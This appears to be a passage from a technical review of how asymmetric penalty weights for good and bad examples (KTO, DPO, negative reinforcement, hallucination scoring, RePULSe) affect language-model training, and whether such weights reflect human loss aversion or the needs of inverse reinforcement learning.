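Standard KTO improved on the starting model by 14.5 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. Without a moving reference point, the gains were 10.5 and 2.7 points. With DPO's curve, the gain on GSM8K was 3.5 points, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell below the starting model's. The shape of the curve therefore mattered more than the reference point, and the improvement did not require unequal weights.

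The straight line's score of 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard probably doesn't measure reasoning, because many of the questions are multiple choice and guessing would score higher. The model may have stopped giving answers in the form the test expects. Standard KTO's score on TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages, fell from 36.3 to 31.2.

These experiments don't measure a fixed contribution from each part, because changing one part can change the best setting for another. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a version of KTO that omits the reference model to save memory. It worked well with a λ_D of 1.75, but its scores on both benchmarks fell by several points at 1.5 or 2. If λ_D and λ_U measured how people feel about good and bad replies, their best values should not depend on whether a reference model is stored.

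Ignoring bad replies does not work well either. In a separate experiment, KTO with only desirable examples averaged 31.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for ordinary training on the same text. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tested a variant of DPO with an adjustable setting. At 1 it is ordinary DPO, and at 0 it trains only on the preferred reply. In between, it mixes the reference model's probabilities with those of the trained model, which weakens the penalty on the rejected reply. Here too an intermediate value worked best, with 0.5 giving the best results on GSM8K and on a test of following instructions. This setting changes the form of the penalty, so 0.5 is not equivalent to a w of 0.5.

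### The comparison with human raters

KTO beat DPO by a wider margin with human judges than with the language model GPT-4 as judge. When Ethayarajh and colleagues paid workers to compare each model's replies with reference answers, KTO's win rate was about 11 percentage points higher than DPO's, a significant difference. The workers skipped prompts that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding. When GPT-4 judged the replies, KTO won 65.2% of the time and DPO won 60.0%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 agreed with about two-thirds of the human judgements.

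This is evidence that people like what KTO produces, but not that they are loss averse about text, because both weights were 1. A win rate would also be a poor test of the weights, since a slightly worse reply and a terrible one both count as a defeat. A better test would be to train models with different values of w and ask people to rate how good or bad each reply is.

### How the software describes the weights

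Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual page for KTO in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, describes KTO as weighting examples "asymmetrically to reflect human loss aversion". But both weights in the library are 1 by default. If a developer supplies pairs of replies, the program splits each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, so there are equal numbers of each. A developer who follows the quick-start instructions with such data will weight good and bad replies identically.

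Further down the page, Hugging Face instead says the weights correct for having more examples of one kind. It advises giving the rarer kind more weight, so that the total weight of desirable examples is between 1 and 4/3 times that of undesirable ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* contains the same contradiction.

Part of the confusion comes from the KTO paper, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues discuss the weights under the heading "Loss Aversion". They reason that by the end of training, every desirable reply should be above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. The labels would then match gains and losses, and the weights would have the same effect as λ. They acknowledge that this isn't true during training.

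They suggest a version closer to prospect theory, in which a desirable reply gets a higher weight below the reference point and a lower one above it, but they left this for future work. The sweep therefore tested unequal weights for the two labels, and a version with a true λ might give different results.

### Giving unsafe behaviour more weight

Research on simulated robots gives some support to the idea that bad examples should count for more when safety is the aim. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapted KTO's training loss for tasks such as steering a drone or a car. Their method, PreSa, learns from recorded stretches of behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe, and from pairs of stretches labelled by which one achieved more of the task's goal.

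The safety part of PreSa uses KTO's logistic curve, with the average score of all the stretches as the reference point. It weights safe and unsafe stretches separately, which Gong and colleagues present as a reflection of loss aversion. They choose the weights through η, the total weight of the safe stretches divided by that of the unsafe ones. KTO's guidelines put the same ratio between 1 and 1.5.

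They varied η on eight tasks from a set of simulations called BulletGym. Reward measures success at the task, and cost measures how far the robot breaks the safety limits, with a cost of up to 1 counting as safe:

| η | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.65 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.42 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.83 | 4 |

The safest setting gave the unsafe examples ten times the total weight of the safe ones, far outside KTO's recommended range. It did not reduce reward much, and an η of 5 was worse on both reward and safety. Results on individual tasks were less regular. In one task, the cost was 0.91 at an η of 0.1, 0.42 at 1, and 9.2 at 5.

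The direction may not hold on other tasks either. In SafetyGym, a second set of simulations, Gong and colleagues used an η of 2, which gives the safe examples more total weight. They also changed β and several other settings, so comparing the two sets of tasks doesn't show why a different η suited each.

An η of 0.1 does not correspond to any particular λ, because its effect depends on the mix of safe and unsafe examples. In one ball-rolling task with the strictest safety limit, the data contained 4,045 safe stretches and 15,955 unsafe ones, so an η of 0.1 makes each unsafe stretch count about 2.5 times as much as a safe one. In a drone task with 11,551 safe and 8,449 unsafe stretches, the same η makes each unsafe stretch count nearly 14 times as much. No person's feelings about danger enter the calculation, and the safety labels came from the simulator's record of costs. Gong and colleagues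 did collect human labels for two simulated driving tasks, but they did not report varying η there.

The size of the weights seems to matter as well as their ratio. On four of the BulletGym tasks, removing the weights, so that every stretch counted equally, raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72. In one of these tasks, equal weights correspond to an η between about 0.2 and 0.7, depending on the safety limit, yet they gave an average cost of 5.49, compared with 0.03 at an η of 0.1 and 0.14 at an η of 0.5. This is probably because the safety part of the training loss competes with the part that learns from preferences, so larger weights strengthen safety overall. Removing the reference point, which also worsened results in KTO, raised the average cost over all eight tasks from 0.81 to 1.93.

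### Whether language models choose as if they were loss averse

If human feedback or an asymmetric training loss made language models loss averse, this might show in how they gamble. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested nine chat models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the main experiment, each simulated participant made 90 choices between an even-odds gamble and a sure amount, with sums of up to £12. A third of the gambles were mixed, meaning they could produce either a gain or a loss. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the models, below the usual human figure of 2.25.

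These estimates allow different exponents for gains and losses, so they depend on the unit of money. For two of the models, Marks and Vollberg also fitted a version that uses the same exponent for both. λ ranged from 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and from 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5 nano, depending on how they presented the choices.

Much of the behaviour looks like a comparison of average payoffs. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. When the two options were equal on average, most models preferred the sure amount. Avoiding the gamble in ties could raise the estimated λ slightly above 1, because the fitted formula has no separate term for a general tendency to refuse gambles.

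Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) included such a term in *Sparks of Rationality* and offered mixed gambles to Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning switched on, the model showed little sign of loss aversion. They also found that reasoning generally moved models towards the option with the highest average payoff.

When Marks and Vollberg instead asked the models how good or bad each win or loss would feel, one amount at a time, eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, one no longer showed this difference and the other rated losses as more intense. McGraw and colleagues had found that comparison also affects people's ratings, making losses weigh more.

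These results don't isolate the effect of the training loss, because Marks and Vollberg used the models as the companies supplied them, and the models also differ in size, training text, human feedback and many other ways. They also tested an older model that had not been trained on human feedback, and its ratings were also more intense for gains than for losses. That result is preliminary, because the prompts were slightly different, but it suggests that the lean towards gains can come from ordinary text. The same might be true of how models choose.

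A model's choices can also change without retraining. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it rejected every mixed gamble, so they could not estimate λ. When they instead shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with fear, it required an extra possible gain before accepting any possible loss. The training loss was the same in all these conditions, so it can't explain the different choices.

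A penalty weight also has no direct effect on a model's choices about money. KTO's weights apply to replies that raters marked as good or bad. If raters approve of replies that calculate the average payoff and accept favourable gambles, a model trained with a w of 2 can learn to do the same, and its λ would be close to 1. To measure the effect of w, researchers would have to train several copies of one model on the same ratings with different weights, then offer every copy the same mixed gambles.

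## Penalties for wrong answers when no human is judging

When people rate a model's replies, unequal weights on good and bad replies might reflect how strongly the raters dislike the bad ones. A program that checks answers has no such dislike, so if right and wrong answers still need different weights, the reason must be how training works or how much harm errors do.

### Learning from correct and incorrect answers

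Developers often train language models on maths problems with known solutions. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. Training then makes correct answers more probable and incorrect ones less probable.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, calculate how training on right and wrong answers affects each possible next fragment of text. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.6, "7" 0.3 and "2" 0.1. If it writes "6" and the answer is wrong, the update pushes "6" down by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and pushes the others up in proportion to their current probabilities, "7" by 0.18 and "2" by 0.06. If it writes "7" and the answer is correct, the update pushes "7" up by 0.21 and the other two down, even if "2" would also have begun a correct solution.

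To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on only its correct answers or only its incorrect ones. They used 7,500 problems from a collection called MATH, with eight new answers to each problem in a batch. They then tested the model on other MATH problems and on a harder competition, AIME 2025. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one answer was correct:

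| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with w at 10 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

With one try per MATH problem, learning only from mistakes did almost as well as PPO. Learning only from correct answers also helped with one try, but with 256 tries the model solved fewer problems than before training. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity, because reinforcing correct answers concentrates probability on solutions the model already produces, whereas penalising mistakes leaves several alternatives open. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, learning only from mistakes raised single-try accuracy on MATH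 to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO, while learning only from correct answers brought no improvement.

The w of 10 comes from multiplying the contribution of correct answers by 0.1. Its advantage on AIME is weak evidence, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gap between 53.3 and 56.7 is one problem. The main comparison also doesn't include the same method with equal weights, so it doesn't show that a w of 10 is better than 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend the method for models that are already strong at the task, since penalising mistakes only helps if the model has good alternatives.

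### When the answers come from an older model

Zhu and colleagues' model learned from answers it had just written. Developers can save time by instead reusing answers from an older copy of the model. For this case, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite asymmetry, emphasising correct answers more, in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*.

The method weights each answer by its score minus a baseline, which is the average score of the eight answers to the same problem plus an offset. If four of the eight are correct, the average is 0, and with no offset the weights are 1 and −1. An offset of −0.1 changes them to 1.1 and −0.9, so w is about 0.8.

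The average alone can make the weights unequal. If six of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.5, so a correct answer gets a weight of 0.5 and an incorrect one gets −1.5. Each mistake counts three times as much as each success, but only because there are a third as many mistakes.

Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH. An older copy of the model wrote the answers, and they replaced that copy every 250 steps. In a test with Llama, all seven runs with an offset of 0 eventually collapsed (accuracy fell sharply), while runs with an offset of −0.1 were stable. Positive offsets, which put more emphasis on mistakes, caused earlier collapse. But a very negative offset slowed learning, and accuracy improved as the offset approached 0 from below.

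They reason that a model has less to learn from another model's mistakes, which it might never make itself. Training on old mistakes can also do damage. When a model learns from new answers, a mistake that has become rare stops appearing in the data, but in a fixed set of old answers it keeps appearing, and each update makes it less probable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how this can continue without limit and eventually ruin the model. The cause is the problem with logarithms described in the first section, not how bad the mistakes are.

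Two later papers, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), interpret the offset as training the model to imitate the older copy. An offset of −0.1 adds 0.1 to the weight of every answer, including the wrong ones, which is the same as adding a small amount of ordinary imitation. This keeps the model from moving too far from the older copy when that copy wrote the answers, but has no effect on average when the model wrote them, because it is then imitating itself.

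*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently tested Arnal and colleagues' method with stale data. The method averaged 48.4 on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on four benchmarks but lower on the three sets of competition problems, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25.

### Why the best balance can change during training

With new answers, it is surprising that the weights matter at all. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer earns a, and an incorrect one costs b. The average score is

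ap − b(1 − p) = (a + b)p − b,

which depends on the model only through p. Whatever a and b are, the way to raise the score is to solve the problem more often. With unlimited samples, learning only from correct answers would therefore move the model in the same direction as learning only from mistakes. The differences that Zhu and colleagues found must come from the practical details of training, such as the limited number of answers, the optimiser, and the fact that they made several updates on each batch, so that later updates used slightly old answers.

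In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio between the total weight of incorrect answers and that of correct ones, keeping it the same for every problem. They tested models with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters on programming, maths and software engineering tasks. Putting more weight on correct answers reduced entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible fragments of text, while putting more weight on incorrect answers increased it.

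Their explanation is that correct answers tend to resemble one another, so reinforcing them pushes the model in the same few directions. Lowering a fragment's probability frees some probability without directing it to any particular fragment. With plain gradient descent, hardly any of it would reach fragments the model never uses. But Adam, the optimiser they used, rescales the updates, so even those fragments' probabilities change noticeably. A little of this counteracts the narrowing, but too much undoes what the model learned earlier.

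They recommend giving correct answers and mistakes equal total weight at first, and giving mistakes more only if entropy collapses. In their runs, mistakes had 2 to 3.3 times the total weight of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 1.25 times for a 32-billion-parameter model. Their method, FADE, adjusts this ratio automatically. The ratio stays at 1 while entropy is on target and rises as entropy falls, to a maximum of about 3.3. When entropy is 0.5 below the target, the ratio is 2, close to many estimates of λ in people. However, the ratio returns to 1 if entropy recovers, and there would be no reason for a weight based on people's feelings to change in that way.

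Decugis and colleagues also cast doubt on part of Zhu and colleagues' explanation. In their experiments, higher entropy did not mean more diverse answers, and success over many tries depended mainly on how much weight difficult problems received. Most mistakes come from hard problems, so a model that learns only from mistakes automatically concentrates on those problems. This could account for some of its advantage at 256 tries.

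These results resolve most of the conflict between the two 2025 papers. When a model trains on answers written by an older copy of itself, giving slightly more weight to the correct ones keeps it close to that copy. When it trains on answers it has just written, equal total weight on correct and wrong answers is a good starting point, and extra weight on the wrong ones helps if its answers are losing variety too quickly.

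A single w describes either case only crudely. *ASymPO* (2026) finds that when answers come from an earlier version of the model, correct and incorrect ones can contribute unequally to training even if their nominal weights balance, because the contributions also depend on the model's current probabilities. A single weight also ignores differences among wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce plausible wrong answers.

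### Charging more for a wrong answer than for "I don't know"

The weights cancel in the formula above because every answer is either right or wrong. If the model can also decline, the ratio of penalty to reward affects whether it should answer, even with unlimited data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to discourage hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability c of being correct, answering earns on average

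c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is above t. A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. For a threshold of 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

With a penalty of 2.25, the model should answer only when it is more than 69% confident, which is the same threshold as for approval in KTO when its weights have that ratio. But as with the medical scans, someone with a λ of 1, who is not loss averse, would choose the same threshold.

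Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the harm that wrong answers do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They suggest stating the threshold in each question instead, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, so one model could be best at every threshold. If the penalty isn't stated, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the scoring rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature* by the same team, repeats the case for changing how benchmarks score models.

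Later benchmarks use different penalties. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, the same as one that declines every question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search a collection of documents before answering. It deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 80%. A product with 80% correct and 20% wrong answers scores 0, while one with 60% correct, 5% wrong and 35% declined scores 0.4. Ordinary accuracy would rank them in the opposite order. The products did not receive the scoring rule, so the scores show how cautious they are by default, not how well they can adapt to a stated penalty.

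Developers can also use such penalties in training. A fixed penalty produces only one level of caution, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. Its own method lets users choose the target, and it largely preserved the models' general abilities. Another approach is to vary the threshold during training, but *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found this unstable. In that paper the model instead states its confidence, p, along with its answer, and the reward averages over all the thresholds. One version of the reward is

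1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is correct, and −p² if it is wrong.

At a stated confidence of 60%, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.84 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.36. At 90%, the reward is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.81. The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being correct.

Under this formula, when the model raises its stated confidence slightly above any threshold t, the extra penalty for being wrong is t/(1 − t) times the extra reward for being right. This ratio is 1 at 50%, 2.25 at 69% and 9 at 90%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that developers can emphasise some thresholds over others without letting the model gain reward by misstating its confidence, as long as they keep this ratio at each threshold. The asymmetry comes from the requirement that the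 model report its confidence honestly, so measuring human loss aversion could not improve it.

### Training against rare bad outputs

Some errors are so rare that a larger penalty hardly affects them. If a model gives a harmful reply one time in a million and training draws 100,000 replies, the chance of drawing even one harmful reply is only about 10%. Until one is drawn, a w of 100 has the same effect on such replies as a w of 1. Yet a system that answers a billion questions would produce about a thousand of them.

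Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, deal with this by searching for the bad replies. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce replies that get a low reward but that the main model might still give. It looks for each reply in proportion to

(probability under the main model) × exp(−β × reward).

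If β is 0.5 and two replies are equally probable, the one whose reward is 4 points lower gets about 7.4 times the emphasis. The main model then learns from two terms. One raises the average reward in the usual way, and the other, weighted by α, lowers the probability of the bad replies. If α is 0, only the first term remains, which is ordinary training.

In a small demonstration, a model completed the prompt "This man is a" with just two fragments, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of swear words and other offensive terms. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. In this case, the extra attention to bad outputs made up for a weakness in the training method without making replies worse on average.

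Larger experiments did involve a trade-off. Zhao and colleagues used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad replies. They counted a reply as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold, and compared RePULSe with several alternatives. One of these reshaped the reward so that low scores counted for more, which is close to giving the training method a loss-averse value function.

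RePULSe produced fewer bad replies for a given average reward than the alternatives. With the smaller model, this advantage appeared only among settings where bad replies were already rare. Developers who use it still have to decide how much average reward to give up for fewer bad replies, which depends on how harmful those replies are.

RePULSe also needs more computing per update because it generates replies from two models, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. Having fewer updates did little harm when the main model had almost finished learning. But when they let the model move further from its starting point, which takes longer, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that had trained for twice as many passes through the data. It is also unclear whether the results apply to much larger models, whose bad replies may be too rare for the second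 model to find.

RePULSe is a less clear example than a program that checks maths, because the reward models in its larger experiments learned from human preferences. The rewards could therefore already reflect any loss aversion in those preferences. But RePULSe adds its extra term because ordinary training rarely samples harmful replies, which would be true even if the people who supplied the preferences were not loss averse.

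### What this implies when people are the judges

Either the way a model learns or the harm its errors do can alone make unequal weights useful, so a w of 2 working best on human ratings is not evidence that the raters are loss averse. The direction of the asymmetry is not evidence either, because training on stale data can work better with more weight on correct answers, however people feel about mistakes.

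Human loss aversion can still add to the other causes of a penalty. Suppose a wrong answer wastes three times as much time as a correct one saves. A user who weighs lost and saved time equally would want a penalty of 3, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If users weigh lost time 1.5 times as heavily as saved time, the penalty that matches their satisfaction rises to 4.5 and the threshold to 82%. Someone who sees only the 4.5 cannot tell how much of it comes from the lost time and how much from users' feelings about it.

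Measuring the minutes separately would give the answer in this example and prevent a developer from counting loss aversion twice. If users had directly rated a wrong answer as 4.5 times as bad as a correct one is good, that rating would already include their λ of 1.5, and multiplying by λ again would raise the threshold to 87%.

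## Learning from loss-averse people: copy the bias or correct for it?

A system that learns what people want from their choices will also pick up traces of their loss aversion. Suppose a woman who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) turns down a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100, and a system will later make similar choices for her. The system could treat her loss aversion as part of what she wants and refuse such tosses. Or it could treat it as a bias in her choices, work out what the money would be worth to her without it, and accept them.

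### Loss aversion as part of the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, normally to earn as much reward as possible on average. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a system to maximise the value that prospect theory assigns to its results. Their example was traffic lights in a simulated road network. The reference point was the delay under fixed-timer lights, so a shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss. The value function used a λ of 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment.

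The choice of λ affects how the lights treat different roads. Suppose a change would save each driver on one road two minutes and delay each driver on an equally busy road by one minute. With a λ of 2.25, the gain counts as 2^0.88 ≈ 1.84 and the loss as 2.25, so the system would reject the change even though it saves time overall. With a λ of 1.31, it would make the change.

Lights trained this way achieved a higher prospect-theory value than lights trained on average delay. This only shows that the training worked, because the first set of lights was trained to maximise that value. The experiment was a simulation, so no drivers compared the results.

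*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) presents a training method that works better on large problems. Standard policy-gradient training tries out actions and adjusts their probabilities in proportion to the total reward of each run. Lepel and Barakat replace that total with a number that reflects its effect on the prospect-theory value. If the person doesn't distort probabilities, this number is the value function applied to the total. With a λ of 2 and value otherwise proportional to money, a run that earns $10 counts as 10 and a run that loses $10 counts as −20.

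In a simple test, the trained system chose a sure gain of 2 over an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing, but chose an even chance of losing 5 or nothing over a sure loss of 2. Prospect theory predicts this pattern, and ordinary training produced the opposite choice in both cases. The value function's λ of 2.5 did not affect the result, because neither choice mixed gains with losses.

With mixed outcomes, it matters whether the value function applies to each result or to the total. Someone with a λ of 2 who judges each coin toss separately would refuse a hundred tosses in a row that each win $150 or lose $100. If she judged the total, she would accept, because the hundred tosses win $2,500 on average and have less than a 2% chance of losing money. Lepel and Barakat use the total, but some earlier methods value each period separately.

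A system that values the total also has to keep track of how much it has already won or lost. With a λ of 2, it would refuse a single coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 at the start, but accept it when $100 ahead, because losing would only bring it back to the reference point.

Lepel and Barakat assume the designer already knows the person's value function, for example from a survey. They warn that learning it from data could reinforce undesirable biases, and that people could misuse such models to manipulate users.

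### What a refused toss reveals

In reward inference, a system observes someone's choices and estimates how much the person wants each outcome, which requires a model of how people choose. Most researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the option with the highest average reward but sometimes make mistakes. In the common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(θ × average reward). If θ is 0.04 per dollar, someone accepts a toss with an average payoff of $25 about 73% of the time. If θ is 0, they choose at random.

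Now suppose the woman with a λ of 2 refuses the $150/$100 toss, and the system assumes that her λ is 1. It calculates that the toss is worth $25 to her, so it might attribute her refusal to a mistake, or to a belief that her chance of winning is below 40%. Ten refusals in a row would be hard to explain as mistakes, because even with θ at 0 the chance of ten is only 1 in 1,024. The system might then conclude that losing $100 would really cost her at least $150, perhaps because she would miss a payment. On that basis, it might spend $140 of her money to prevent a $100 loss.

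Assuming a λ of 2 for someone whose λ is 1 causes the opposite problem. Suppose losing $100 would also trigger a $60 bank fee. She would then lose $5 on average, so she refuses the toss. A λ of 2 predicts that refusal even without a fee, so the refusal gives the system no evidence that a fee exists. If the system corrects for her supposed loss aversion, it will accept the toss for her.

An error like this is harder to notice when the loss has no price. Suppose a home robot can take a shortcut that might scratch a table, and that without loss aversion the owner would mind a scratch exactly as much as she would like to gain $100. The robot learns how much she would need to win to accept an even chance of that gain or a scratch. It then divides the answer by the λ it assumes:

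| Owner's λ | Gain she asks for | Cost of a scratch if the robot assumes λ is 1 | Cost if it assumes λ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $50 | $25 |

With the first owner, a robot that assumes a λ of 1 would give up $150 to avoid a scratch. With the second, a robot that assumes a λ of 2 would scratch the table to gain $70. The third row matters because many people are loss tolerant.

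More choices of this kind would not help, because they only reveal λ multiplied by the cost. The robot could instead ask how much the owner would pay to prevent a scratch that would otherwise definitely happen. Both outcomes are then losses, so λ cancels and she should answer $100. But this requires the further assumption that her λ is the same for money as for furniture. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that looking for the simplest combined explanation of one data set is not enough for a system to learn both a person's goals and how they make choices.

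The same difficulty affects learning from ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the training loss is not fully defined until someone specifies how people's preferences relate to their goals.

### Predicting cautious people

A robot can use a model of human choice without deciding whether the person is making a mistake. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared a model based on prospect theory with a noisily rational one. In the first study, 30 online participants imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them return the car late and pay a different fine. The light had either a 5% or a 95% chance of turning red.

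Most people stopped in both cases, although accelerating was better on average when the chance was 5%. Kwon and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. The prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The prospect-theory model did better in the 5% case, and the two models did not differ significantly in the other.

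In the second study, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 online respondents chose the stable tower. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7 and the other model scored −1.3.

Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. With the noisily rational model, the robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory model, they finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated the robot more efficient, but their preference for working with it was not quite statistically significant.

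In the online cup study, Kwon and colleagues scored the prospect-theory and noisily rational models on the same choices they had used to fit them. This favours the prospect-theory model, which has more adjustable parameters, but it isn't the only reason for the result. If most people choose the option with the lower average reward, a noisily rational model can't do better than predict an even split.

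However, neither study tests loss aversion. The driving outcomes were a fine or no fine, and the cup-stacking outcomes were points or no points, so nobody compared a gain with a loss. The better predictions must have come from other parts of prospect theory, such as how people distort probabilities.

### Recovering goals from biased choices

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether a system could infer people's goals from biased choices. They used simulated people, because researchers can't check an inference against a real person's goals without first assuming something about that person's biases. They gave the simulated people eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and a "prospect bias" that multiplied the value of losses.

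When the system wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had learned nothing from the person's choices. But with the correct model, it could learn more from people with most of the biases than from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed their goal. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about half of the missing information about their goals, while those who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none.

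The one exception was prospect bias, which never led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour in randomly generated decision problems, however strong the bias was. This may be because loss aversion changes the point at which people start refusing risks but doesn't make their choices depend more on their goals. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because the value function also flattened large gains and losses.

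Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a system given the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one that modelled people as noisily rational.

### How accurate the model has to be

In the scratched-table example, the error in the inferred cost is proportional to the error in λ. Assuming a λ of 1.8 instead of 2 would raise the cost from $100 to about $111, which would change only close decisions. But this assumes the rest of the model is right, including how the owner judges probabilities and whether she simply dislikes gambling.

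Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions can vary continuously, a model of a person's behaviour can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very large error about their goals. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen in practice.

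They also proved a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that once a change in someone's goals has made an action less attractive, a further change in the same direction won't make it attractive again. The average squared error in the inferred goals is then at most a constant times the error in the model, so halving the model's error halves this limit. In experiments with simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred goals.

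Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' measure of errors about goals would count doubling every reward as a large error, even though the system would make exactly the same decisions. They use a measure that is zero only when two sets of goals rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, and conclude that very small errors in the model can lead to very large errors about goals. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of goals fits the data best, which is usually false. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody will be able to remove these problems completely, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

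*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies systems that are wrong about which options a person had. For example, if a shopper couldn't properly assess the cheaper of two packages, a robot might wrongly conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the system moves towards the opposite of the person's real goal. Some of these errors do less harm than others, and the paper suggests that designers may be able to reduce the harm by leaning towards the safer kind.

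Whether it is safer to guess λ too low or too high depends on what is at stake. If the robot assumes too low a λ, it will be too cautious, and if it assumes too high a λ, it will be too careless. Assuming a λ of 1 is therefore safer for a loss-averse owner when damage is hard to undo, but it builds her loss aversion into the robot's goal by making a $100 scratch count as $200.

### Is loss aversion a mistake or a preference?

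Researchers often settle by definition whether a system should copy a person's loss aversion or correct for it. Chan and colleagues treat a person's goal as what remains after removing the bias, while Prashanth and colleagues treat loss aversion as one of the preferences a system should serve. Neither approach tests whether people would want the correction.

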